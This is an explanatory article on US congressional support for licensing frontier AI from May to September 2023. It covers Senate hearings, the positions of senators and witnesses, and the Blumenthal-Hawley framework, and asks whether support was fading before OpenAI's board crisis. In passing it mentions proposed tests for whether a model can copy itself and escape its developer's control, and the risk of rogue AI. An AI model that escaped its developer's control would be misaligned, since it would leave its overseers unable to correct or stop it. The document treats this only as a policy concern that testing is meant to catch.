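# Was US support for licensing frontier AI fading before the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023?

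## What was proposed, and what does the backlash explanation claim?

In 2023 the US Congress considered whether companies should need the federal government's permission to build or release the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. The question became urgent after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate panel for a new agency to grant this permission. Several senators spoke in favour of the idea, but Congress never passed such a law.

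One explanation for the failure of licensing is that the OpenAI board crisis discredited the people who had warned Washington about the dangers of AI, and licensing lost support as a result. The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. Because this explanation depends on dates, it is easier to check than most claims about political mood. If support for licensing was already falling in September, the firing cannot have started the decline.

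### What a licence would require

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. In 2023 the usual example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Under licensing, a developer needs permission from a government agency, which can refuse or withdraw it, before training or releasing such a model. Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away from a company that broke safety standards. A licensing scheme needs a threshold for which models it covers, standards for applicants to meet, officials competent to judge applications, and a penalty for proceeding without a licence. It also has to set when developers must apply. Nobody knows quite what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but if the agency waits until release, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

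Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, distinguished two functions of a licence in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). A licence shuts out everyone who lacks one, and it imposes duties on everyone who holds one. His example is an English law of 1552 that required alehouses to get licences so that the authorities could hold the licensees responsible for disorder. The two functions are easy to separate, and most alternatives to licensing keep some of the duties but drop the exclusion.

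Licensing would treat a frontier model like a new drug, which nobody may sell in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trial results and approved it. The alternatives would treat the model like a toaster, which can go on sale without anyone's approval, though the government can press for a recall if it starts catching fire. These alternatives differ in how much paperwork they would require.

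Registration and reporting are the closest to licensing on paper. The developer must tell the government that a model exists, or hand over its test results, but does not have to wait for approval. Under self-certification, the developer declares that it meets a standard, and the government can later check the declaration and penalise a false one. The existing-agency approach creates no AI regulator and leaves medical AI to the medical regulator, lending software to the financial regulators, and so on.

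Testing rules cause the most confusion because any of these systems can include them. Under a licensing system, a model that fails its tests stays off the market, while a reporting rule only requires the developer to report the failure. Wheeler noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, had called for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) without requiring a licence.

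Wheeler opposed licensing AI because he had overseen more than three million licences to use the airwaves and thought they had mostly enriched the firms lucky enough to hold them. But he wanted binding standards and a new federal agency to enforce them, and he called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". Counting everyone who favoured "AI regulation", or even "an AI agency", as a supporter of licensing would therefore wrongly include him.

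### Who could have enacted it

Only Congress can create a federal agency with the power to forbid a private company from releasing a product. A president can set up an office and order existing agencies to use powers Congress has already given them. An executive order could therefore require reporting, but little more without a new law.

A statute begins when a member of either chamber introduces a bill. The leadership refers it to a committee, which may hold hearings or amend it, and which normally has to approve it before the full chamber takes it up. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, while the House needs a simple majority. Both chambers must pass the same text, which becomes law if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The new agency then needs a budget, staff and written rules before it can license anything.

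In 2023 Democrats and their allies held 51 Senate seats and Republicans held the House, so a licensing law needed many votes from both parties. An outline without bill text and a hearing where senators speak warmly of licensing both come before winning those votes.

### The firing

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI removed Altman, saying without further detail that he "was not consistently candid in his communications". Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered both men a new research unit. More than seven hundred employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board. Suspicion fell on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the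 most good with each charitable dollar and that had paid for early research into the long-term dangers of AI. Two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the movement, as Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. A third, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told staff that the removal was needed to ensure that OpenAI's work "benefits all of humanity", and some of them took this as a complaint that the company was moving too fast. The movement already had a bad reputation because its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had defrauded the customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

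### The backlash explanation at full strength

The case for the backlash explanation starts with who was advocating strict AI rules in Washington before the firing. Altman was the friendly face from industry, and a network of researchers and congressional staff with ties to effective altruism worked behind the scenes. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main foundation, had given $55 million to create Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* reported that several Washington insiders described the centre's scholars as a big influence on White House thinking. According to POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had picked to look into AI.

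The firing set these two sources of support against each other. People from the safety network appeared to have removed the one executive who was asking Congress for rules, and to have nearly destroyed a company that investors valued at up to $90 billion. They then lost within a week. The argument is that legislators now had good reason to keep their distance from the safety network, technology companies no longer needed to humour it, and licensing, its most demanding proposal, was the easiest to drop.

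The backlash explanation requires only that people in Washington believed at the time that the board had acted out of fear of AI. That was probably not the board's motive, or not its only one. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices, and Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for less than three days, also denied that a specific disagreement on safety lay behind it. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described memos by Sutskever and others that alleged a string of deceptions by Altman, which fits the board's original complaint about his candour.

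Parts of this view were common in commentary that week. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup* came closest to the whole, suggesting that the directors might have "kicked off a backlash against the AI ethics movement writ large". Newton thought the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks", and expected it to be a long time before anyone else in the industry tried anything difficult. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, drew the parallel with Bankman-Fried. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere's CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023) reported that the head of Cohere, a rival AI company, had written to his staff about effective altruism's "self righteousness". Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described a "burst of momentum" for the opposite camp, the accelerationists, who want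 AI to advance as fast as possible.

That is good evidence of a damaged reputation but much weaker evidence about Congress. Neither Newton nor Gizmodo discussed licensing, and we can't infer how a senator would vote from a chief executive's letter to staff in the AI business.

The explanation is weakest in its step from reputation to legislation, because the same events also supported the opposite conclusion. If a board designed to put safety ahead of profit could not withstand investors and staff for a week, perhaps the government should take over that role. Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued on 28 November, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, that a society that wants to slow the technology down will have to legislate. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) described accelerationists scorning the board while their opponents called for rapid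 regulation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of effective altruism's prominent backers, said during the turmoil that he now questioned the merits of running companies on the movement's philosophy, but someone who shares that doubt about company boards might want licences more than before. A news report from those days, *Altman’s OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking*, said the episode could either heighten Washington's interest in extreme risks or discredit it.

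Later writers agreed that the safety movement had lost, but they mostly dated the loss to a moment other than the board crisis. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) comes closest to supporting the backlash explanation, since it was prompted by Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in May 2024, a late consequence of Altman's firing. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* attributed the change to the technology industry's more optimistic account of AI and dated it to 2024. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a harsh critic of the movement, also chose 2024. Her review of the year, Techdirt's *2024*, blamed second thoughts about the European Union's AI Act and the fight over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. She did not mention the firing. Neither did the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote in The Irish Times' *To make artificial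 intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) that the movement's high point was probably March 2023, when many well-known figures signed a call to halt AI development for six months. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency two months after that call.

### Four accounts and their predictions

These disagreements lead to four accounts of what happened to licensing. Each implies something about the months before and after 17 November.

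| Account | What the record should show before the firing | What it should show after |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash: support rose, then fell | New senators and companies endorse licences; outlines turn into draft bills | Supporters go quiet or change their minds within weeks or months, and some give the firing as a reason |
| Earlier decline | Proposals shift from permission towards reporting; companies qualify what they said in May | The same drift, at about the same speed |
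| Never broad enough | A small group of supporters that hardly grows | The same small group, still in favour |
| Later failure | Steady or growing support | Licensing proposals continue into 2024, then lose to some later cause |

Cowen's date favours an earlier decline, although he was writing about a movement, not counting votes. There were other signs of resistance before the firing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 5,200-word manifesto for faster technology in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Altman said on a podcast shortly before he lost his job that he had "sort of become a villain" for asking Congress to regulate the most capable models and leave the rest alone. But vocal opposition in October doesn't show that support was falling. It is equally consistent with the third account, in which licensing had a few prominent supporters from the beginning and never gained many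 more. Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023) reported that Altman's talk of existential threats had put some congressional offices off, but did not say that any of them had ever supported licensing.

Remarks by Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, support the later-failure account. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that in April 2024 he called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" and said that doubts about them seemed to be spreading. He had by then spent months talking with IBM and its allies. If scepticism was still spreading five months after the firing, some support must have remained until then, and lobbying is a cause unrelated to OpenAI's board.

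The explanations overlap. A coalition can be both too small to pass a law and shrinking. The firing could have hurt reputations and scared off a handful of supporters from a bill that was going to fail anyway. The backlash explanation differs from the others only in requiring that support was rising, or at least steady, until mid-November and began to fall soon afterwards.

### What counts as evidence

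The most useful evidence is a change in one person's position. If a senator asks for licences in one month and only for reporting in a later one, the proposal has softened between two known dates, and differences between senators cannot explain the change. New endorsements also count as evidence, but only if the endorser calls for permission that an agency can refuse, not just for "guardrails".

Introducing a bill is weaker evidence of support than co-sponsors and committee votes, because one member can do it alone with little effort. The progress of a substitute, such as a reporting duty, is even harder to interpret. Some people back reporting as a first step towards licences and others back it to avoid them, and only their own explanations can show which motive they have.

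Company positions need the most careful interpretation. A firm that can afford lawyers may like licences because its smaller rivals cannot afford them. Four days after the firing, Axios reported that some people in Washington already suspected this motive behind the licensing proposal. The general danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, for example by keeping out their competitors. So an endorsement from a large AI company may have lost licensing as much support as it gained, and a company that went quiet did not necessarily harm the proposal.

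The absence of a licensing law at the end of 2023 is weak evidence for any of the four accounts, including the backlash explanation, because all four would lead us to expect it. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills introduced, and even popular bills often fail. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national data privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Drafting also takes months, and the House had no elected speaker for three weeks of October 2023.

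## How much support did licensing have in Congress from May to July 2023?

In mid-May 2023, two US senators said clearly that developers should need a licence for powerful AI systems. By the end of July four had, counting Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican whose idea of a licence was much weaker than Sam Altman's. Most of the evidence comes from two hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

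### What the witnesses asked for on 16 May

Altman testified on 16 May beside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In a tentative opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above "a threshold of capabilities", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He was more definite when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what they would do as king or queen for a day. He called for a licensing agency, audits by independent experts, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control.

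Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure was compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, but the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought harder but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and models that could help create new biological agents.

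The example about beliefs could have applied broadly, since Marcus had already told the senators about research suggesting that chatbots change their users' political views. But Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licence was not meant for what models could do at the time. He thought it would be needed as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It is therefore unclear whether his scheme would have covered even GPT-4, and a senator could have agreed with him without wanting to restrict any product then on sale.

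Marcus focused mainly on how products are released, and his model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case, explaining to qualified outside reviewers why the benefits outweigh the harms. The new agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus wanted the agency to have cabinet rank because he thought the risks were too numerous and changing too quickly for existing agencies to handle separately. He also warned the senators that regulatory capture could "keep out the little players".

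IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and not the underlying technology, an approach Montgomery called precision regulation. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and an algorithm used in an election would be subject to disclosure requirements covering its data and performance. She argued that existing regulators could start on this, while setting up a new agency might slow action on present harms. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered "I don't think so". She conceded, however, that some AI tools might need a licence.

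Two Democrats found weak points in IBM's plan. Chris Coons of Delaware told Montgomery that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Hirono asked how rules for specific uses of AI would work when the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. Cory Booker of New Jersey then asked Montgomery, the only witness against a new agency, whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she replied "absolutely".

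### Where the senators stood

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, lists thirteen senators as present. Four of them (Graham, Booker, Dick Durbin of Illinois and Peter Welch of Vermont) sat on the full committee but not the subcommittee. The table sorts all thirteen by what they said that day about licences or a new AI agency.

| Position on 16 May | Democrats | Republicans |
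|---|---|---|
| Endorsed licences | Welch | Graham |
| Interested in an agency or in how licences would work | Booker, Durbin, Hirono, Ossoff | None |
| Doubtful | Blumenthal | Hawley, Kennedy |
| Silent on both | Coons, Klobuchar, Padilla | Blackburn |

Graham was the most emphatic. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and he wanted the same for AI. He advised the committee to empower "an agency that issues them a license and can take it away". Altman agreed with him throughout.

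Welch came to the same conclusion for a different reason. He had served in both chambers and had decided that Congress could not keep up with technology, so it would "absolutely have to have an agency". The year before, he had introduced a House bill to create a digital commission, which Michael Bennet of Colorado sponsored in the Senate, and he planned to reintroduce it. The agency he described would deal with social media as well as AI. Near the end, he took up Graham's nuclear comparison and said, "You don't build an AI system without getting a license". He also wanted independent testing.

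The four interested senators did not endorse licensing. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked which existing agency could meet the challenge and hoped Congress would create a great new one, but did not mention licences. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and wanted Welch to keep working on the right agency for AI. Ossoff asked the most precise questions about what a licence would cover, but took no position.

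Hirono is the hardest to classify. She could not envision a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, and she noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. But when Altman said that AGI would call for a licensing scheme, she answered "I agree", and she finished by warning that any scheme would need a lot of thought. A stricter reader might move her down to the doubtful row.

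Kennedy's place in that group is hard to dispute. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might harm it by rushing to regulate. When Marcus recommended an FDA-style review, Kennedy called the recommendation a good one but added, "I'm not sure I agree with it".

Hawley said an AI agency might work, but he doubted agencies in general because they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to give injured people a federal right to sue AI companies. When Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself.

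Blumenthal is the most surprising name in that row, because he later became a leading advocate of licensing. His opening statement asked for testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on the most dangerous uses and legal liability, but did not mention licences. He thought AI needed rules, but as a former state attorney general he worried about whether a new agency could enforce them well. Near the end he told the witnesses that "you can create 10 new agencies", but that companies would "run circles around" them if they lacked money and scientific expertise. He said government regulation had five failures for every success. The agencies he named included the FDA, which was Marcus's model, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman had offered as a precedent for global rules. In his closing remarks he conceded that the slowness of Congress might be a reason to create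 a new agency after all.

The senators who were silent on licensing raised other subjects. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about false election information and payment for local news, Alex Padilla of California about languages other than English, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about songwriters' rights and privacy. Coons discussed the values built into models and international cooperation, and criticized IBM's plan. Their silence suggests that licensing was not the subject they most wanted to ask about, but we can't infer from it how they would have voted, because each senator had only about seven minutes in the first round.

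In May, therefore, two senators supported licences and four (Graham, Welch, Durbin and Booker) supported a new agency. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) made support sound much wider in a summary it wrote that day. It reported that members had called for a federal agency and that the witnesses advocated licensing, without distinguishing Montgomery from the other two. *Oversight of AI*, by another law firm, Gibson Dunn, was more careful. It found general agreement that AI should be regulated, but varied views on how and how far. With only two senators in favour of licences in May, support had little room to fall, but starting from Akin Gump's summary would make the later failure of licensing look like a collapse.

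Altman's warm reception probably added to this impression. Axios noted that both parties usually grill technology executives but welcomed Altman. About 60 members of Congress had dined with him the night before and asked him questions for more than two hours. Representative Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the AI Caucus, praised him afterwards as forthcoming. But neither attending the dinner nor liking Altman committed members to supporting the agency he proposed. In the same report, Axios warned that a new agency could struggle to get staff and money, as existing agencies already did.

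### The July reports of momentum

On 10 July Axios reported that licensing was "gaining steam in Congress". The article's most important evidence was that Hawley, who had told Altman eight weeks earlier that people should simply sue, had since included a licensing regime in his own framework for AI legislation. He said he had discussed the idea with Blumenthal.

But Hawley told Axios that the licence he had in mind would be "more of a disclosure regiment", with some guardrails that a company would have to meet. He did not want a burdensome system that only the largest firms could satisfy, because he was already worried that AI would transfer power to corporations that were too big.

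Hawley's proposal was a light form of licensing if an agency could refuse a licence to a company that failed to meet the guardrails, but only registration if any company that filed the right disclosures would get one. He didn't say which he meant. Either way, his version required less of developers than Altman's, which included tests that could keep a finished model off the market.

Blumenthal told Axios that smaller companies could be given a way to comply, but he did not explain how. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with the Senate's work on AI, committed himself to less. He said they aimed to supply a general framework and let the committees with jurisdiction work out the solutions.

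The report of momentum rested on one clear change of position in Congress and on support from industry. Microsoft had followed Altman with a plan for licensing highly capable models, while Google and IBM preferred existing agencies. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights predicted that once there was a specific bill, companies would say that every proposal was not quite right, as they had with social media.

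### What the witnesses asked for on 25 July

The witnesses at the subcommittee's next hearing on AI regulation were more worried about extreme dangers. They were Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had helped invent the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments as a start but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

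In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, Bengio recommended licensing people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm. Independent auditors would have access, and systems with unacceptable risks would face restrictions. He thought good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by perhaps a factor of a hundred, but that bad actors would ignore the rules, so governments also needed research on countermeasures. He wanted a single agency because nobody could predict which rules would be needed in three years, and because the United States would need one voice in talks with other countries.

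Russell supported licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. He put most of his effort into a further proposal to take systems off the market if they broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company would have to show that its system would never break those rules again before returning it to the market. Russell expected the threat of going out of business to make developers learn how their own systems worked.

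Amodei's proposal came close to licensing, though he never asked for a licence by name. He was most worried about biological weapons, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make them. Existing AI tools could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they could fill in all of them within two or three years. He therefore wanted new models to pass a battery of safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all". Outside testers and government national-security experts would run some of the tests.

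A developer whose model must pass a test before release effectively needs permission to release it, provided the government can enforce the result. Amodei said he was agnostic about whether the enforcer should be a new agency or an existing one with more powers. He cared more about speed and about money for the science of testing, since without reliable tests the system would be "a rubber stamp". A count of who used the word "licence" in July would include Hawley but not Amodei, although Amodei was asking for the stricter rule.

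### How the senators responded

Blumenthal's position had changed considerably since May. "I've come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", he said in his opening statement. He listed rules on which he saw bipartisan consensus forming, starting with a licensing regime for companies engaged in "high-risk AI development". The list also included outside testing, preferably by the new agency, limits on uses related to elections and nuclear war, and transparency about what models could do.

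Blumenthal, like Bengio, spoke of licensing developers, whereas Altman had spoken of licensing any effort above a certain capability, which suggests an application for each large model. Under Blumenthal's version, a company might get one licence and build several models under it, so how much this restrained the company would depend on the conditions attached. No senator or witness settled this question.

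Blumenthal still had doubts about agencies in July. He told the witnesses that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and he wanted private lawsuits as a check on the new one. He still insisted that it have enforcement powers and resources, whatever it was called. In May these worries had made him hesitate over creating an agency, but in July he used them to work out how to design it. He asked about qualifications for testers, a way to shut down dangerous systems, and a duty to report serious failures. All three witnesses nodded at the reporting duty.

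No other senator at the hearing took up licensing. Hawley's opening remarks were about the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, a bill he and Blumenthal had introduced a few weeks earlier. It would deny AI companies the protection that Section 230 gives internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then asked about the danger to chip supplies if China invaded Taiwan and about low-paid workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. When he asked each witness to name one or two things Congress should do, Russell said there was no doubt that an agency would be necessary. Hawley thanked him, listened to the other witnesses' answers, and then asked whether AI companies should pay people for using their data.

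This was two weeks after Hawley had told Axios about his licensing plan, so his silence doesn't suggest he had dropped it, though it does give an idea of his priorities. His office's account of the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led with supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms.

Klobuchar returned to fake election material and asked about telephone scams that use a relative's cloned voice. Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. She concluded that Congress would have to "mandate a structure", but she was asking about privacy and did not describe an agency or a licence. Ossoff attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), but Hendrix's transcript has no questions from him.

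Blumenthal closed by praising the "bipartisan unanimity" in the room. *The Future is Here* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, repeated the phrase to describe agreement on regulating AI. That reading is fair, because Blumenthal had been speaking of the need for "guidance from the federal government". But the phrase is not evidence of agreement on licences, which only one of the senators had discussed.

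### How deep the support was

Support for licensing appears to have been rising in the summer of 2023. The best evidence available is that two senators changed their minds. Blumenthal had doubted new agencies but came to ask for one that issued licences, and Hawley, who had favoured only lawsuits, came to favour a weak form of licence as well. Graham and Welch did not attend the July hearing, but nothing in the two hearings suggests that either had become less supportive. This counts against any account in which support for licensing was already declining by July, and it fits the first half of the backlash explanation.

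Only four senators had endorsed licensing in some form, far short of the 60 votes a bill would normally need. But two were from each party, which was a better start than four Democrats would have been. Blumenthal and Hawley also led the subcommittee together, so they could call more hearings and present a proposal as bipartisan from the beginning.

But the senators at the hearings are a poor sample of the Senate. All thirteen who attended in May sat on the Judiciary Committee, and the five who attended in July had all been there in May. They were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, since they chose to attend and four of them were not on the subcommittee. We should not infer from two supporters among these thirteen that about fifteen of the hundred senators supported licensing.

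The drop from thirteen senators to five is weaker evidence than it looks. Blumenthal said many senators were flying back to Washington on the day of the July hearing, which began in the afternoon. The May hearing was a draw because it was Altman's first testimony to Congress.

Senators could also support licensing at this stage without having to vote on a bill, choose a threshold or find money for the agency. Funding the agency would have been difficult. Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was flowing into start-ups working on general AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and he did not think any government agency could match it. A regulator that could judge the companies' work would have to compete with them for some of the same scientists.

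Senators also did not have to defy the best-known company in the industry to support licensing. Durbin could not remember large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal had heard many industries welcome rules in general and then object to each specific one, so he knew this support could change quickly. He thought the witnesses in May were sincere, but he had not yet shown them a bill.

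The Judiciary Committee could act on technology when it had bills to consider. Durbin said that in the week before Altman testified, it had approved four bills on the abuse of children online, all by unanimous roll-call votes. By the end of July, it had no comparable bill on licensing to vote on. The AI bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced together was about lawsuits, the remedy Hawley had preferred in May.

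## Did the September 2023 licensing framework show support growing?

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page outline for an AI law, with licensing as its first item. This framework is the strongest evidence that support for licensing was not fading by the autumn. In it, the two senators committed themselves more firmly to a position they had reached by July. But no new senators seem to have joined them, and they had not published a bill when OpenAI's board fired Altman ten weeks later.

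### The licence in the framework

The outline, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

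The body could audit companies that applied for licences. It might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general, a job both senators had once held. It would also report on AI's effects on employment and keep a public database of models and their serious failures. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to prevent regulatory capture, which had been Hawley's main objection to agencies in May.

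The senators' framework went further than Altman's proposal in one respect. Altman meant his licence for future models, whereas the senators' example, GPT-4, had been on the market since March. But their conditions were probably easier to meet than his pre-release tests, because the senators wanted developers to have a testing programme but did not say what should happen to a model that did badly in it.

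Hawley and Blumenthal also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, and they never wrote that the body could refuse or revoke a licence. Still, they made licences conditional on the four programmes, and there would be little point in auditing applicants if nobody could be turned down. It is fair to count the framework as licensing, though a hostile drafter could have turned the same words into a registration bill. Supporters read it as licensing. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict rules for advanced AI, described companies having to "apply for and receive a license".

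### What the senators left open

The framework's largest gap is its licensing threshold. The senators gave no legal test for "sophisticated", such as an amount of computing power or a list of dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Policy, which wholeheartedly supported the licensing provision, wrote that the eventual bill must contain specific criteria. It wanted thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as algorithms improved, and a fast-track exemption for systems that plainly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Helen Toner worked, made the more basic point that the government would have to define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted AI firms to address before it could license them appropriately.

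Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did not mention open models, which anyone can download and modify. A licensing body could stop a company from offering a chatbot on its website, but it could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded. The omission is a little surprising, because the senators had written to Meta about this sort of problem after one of its models leaked online.

The senators also did not explain where the body would find its experts, how many it would need or who would pay them. Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). But she doubted that one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing, and said this was where she got "a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea". The conflict-of-interest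 rules could make recruitment harder, since many of the people who best understood frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

Leaving these questions open was normal for a one-page outline, and it probably helped two senators with different views of regulation sign the same document. But they had not yet made the decisions most likely to divide them.

### The hearing of 12 September

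Four days after releasing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on it. Blumenthal said they had circulated it to invite comment and had "no pride of authorship". The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded seven senators as present, all of whom had attended the May hearing.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave licensing its clearest support. In his written testimony, which the company published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". At the hearing he said a licensing regime was "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, but not sufficient for every issue. He wanted an independent agency to oversee advanced models and high-risk uses, while existing regulators learned to assess AI in their own fields, with the FDA, for example, still approving drugs. TechTarget's *AI regulation talks heat up among U.S. policymakers*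 reported that Smith opposed a single agency to oversee licensing. This overstates his point that one agency or one licensing regime could not deal with everything.

Ossoff asked whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to deploy it, which the framework had not specified. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. A developer might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, but would not need permission until the model was ready for release. He compared this to aviation, where Boeing can build a new plane but cannot sell it to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it as safe.

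This rule was less strict than a licence to train, because the company could build the model first, but it was stricter than the framework in one way, since someone would have to judge the finished model. By September, people in Washington were using the word "licence" for at least four different arrangements.

| Proposal | What would need a licence | What the licence would depend on |
|---|---|---|
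| Altman, May | Any effort above a capability threshold | Passing safety tests before release |
| Hawley, July | AI companies | Disclosures and some guardrails |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September | Companies developing models like GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses | Registering information and maintaining the four programmes |
| Smith, September | Frontier models and the riskiest applications | Certification, in effect, that the model is safe |

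Smith acknowledged that the threshold was hard to set. He asked Ossoff to imagine an academic's open-source model that did only four things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. It would need far less computing power than GPT-4, so a threshold based on size would not cover it. He also warned against making licences so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them.

Smith's support for licensing did not require Microsoft to change anything that day. Hawley wanted him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot above 13, and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith meant the one proposed in the framework, and he did not agree to raise the age.

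William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, supported licensing much more narrowly. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to enhanced licensing" when necessary. But he thought AI's risks depended on its use, and contrasted a model that decides on a medical procedure with one that controls the temperature in a building. He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence science fiction. When Ossoff asked about dangerous models spreading across borders, Dally said most models would fit on a large USB drive and that developers who could not train them in the United States would do it elsewhere. He concluded that the government could regulate the use and deployment of models but would struggle to regulate their creation. Nvidia sold chips for training models, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion.

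Smith celebrated the framework. *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Tolentino, 2023) says Dally did too, but he never mentioned it in his spoken testimony. He would have been comfortable with licences for medical AI, but that is very different from requiring a licence for GPT-4.

The third witness, the Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, neither endorsed nor opposed licences. He argued that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but are "half measures", because companies reduce them to box-checking. That criticism applies to the framework's proposed licence, which was based largely on audits and internal programmes. Hartzog praised the senators for bringing many tools to the problem, but he wanted Congress to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He differed from the framework most clearly on facial recognition, which it would license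 companies to develop, while he wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public spaces.

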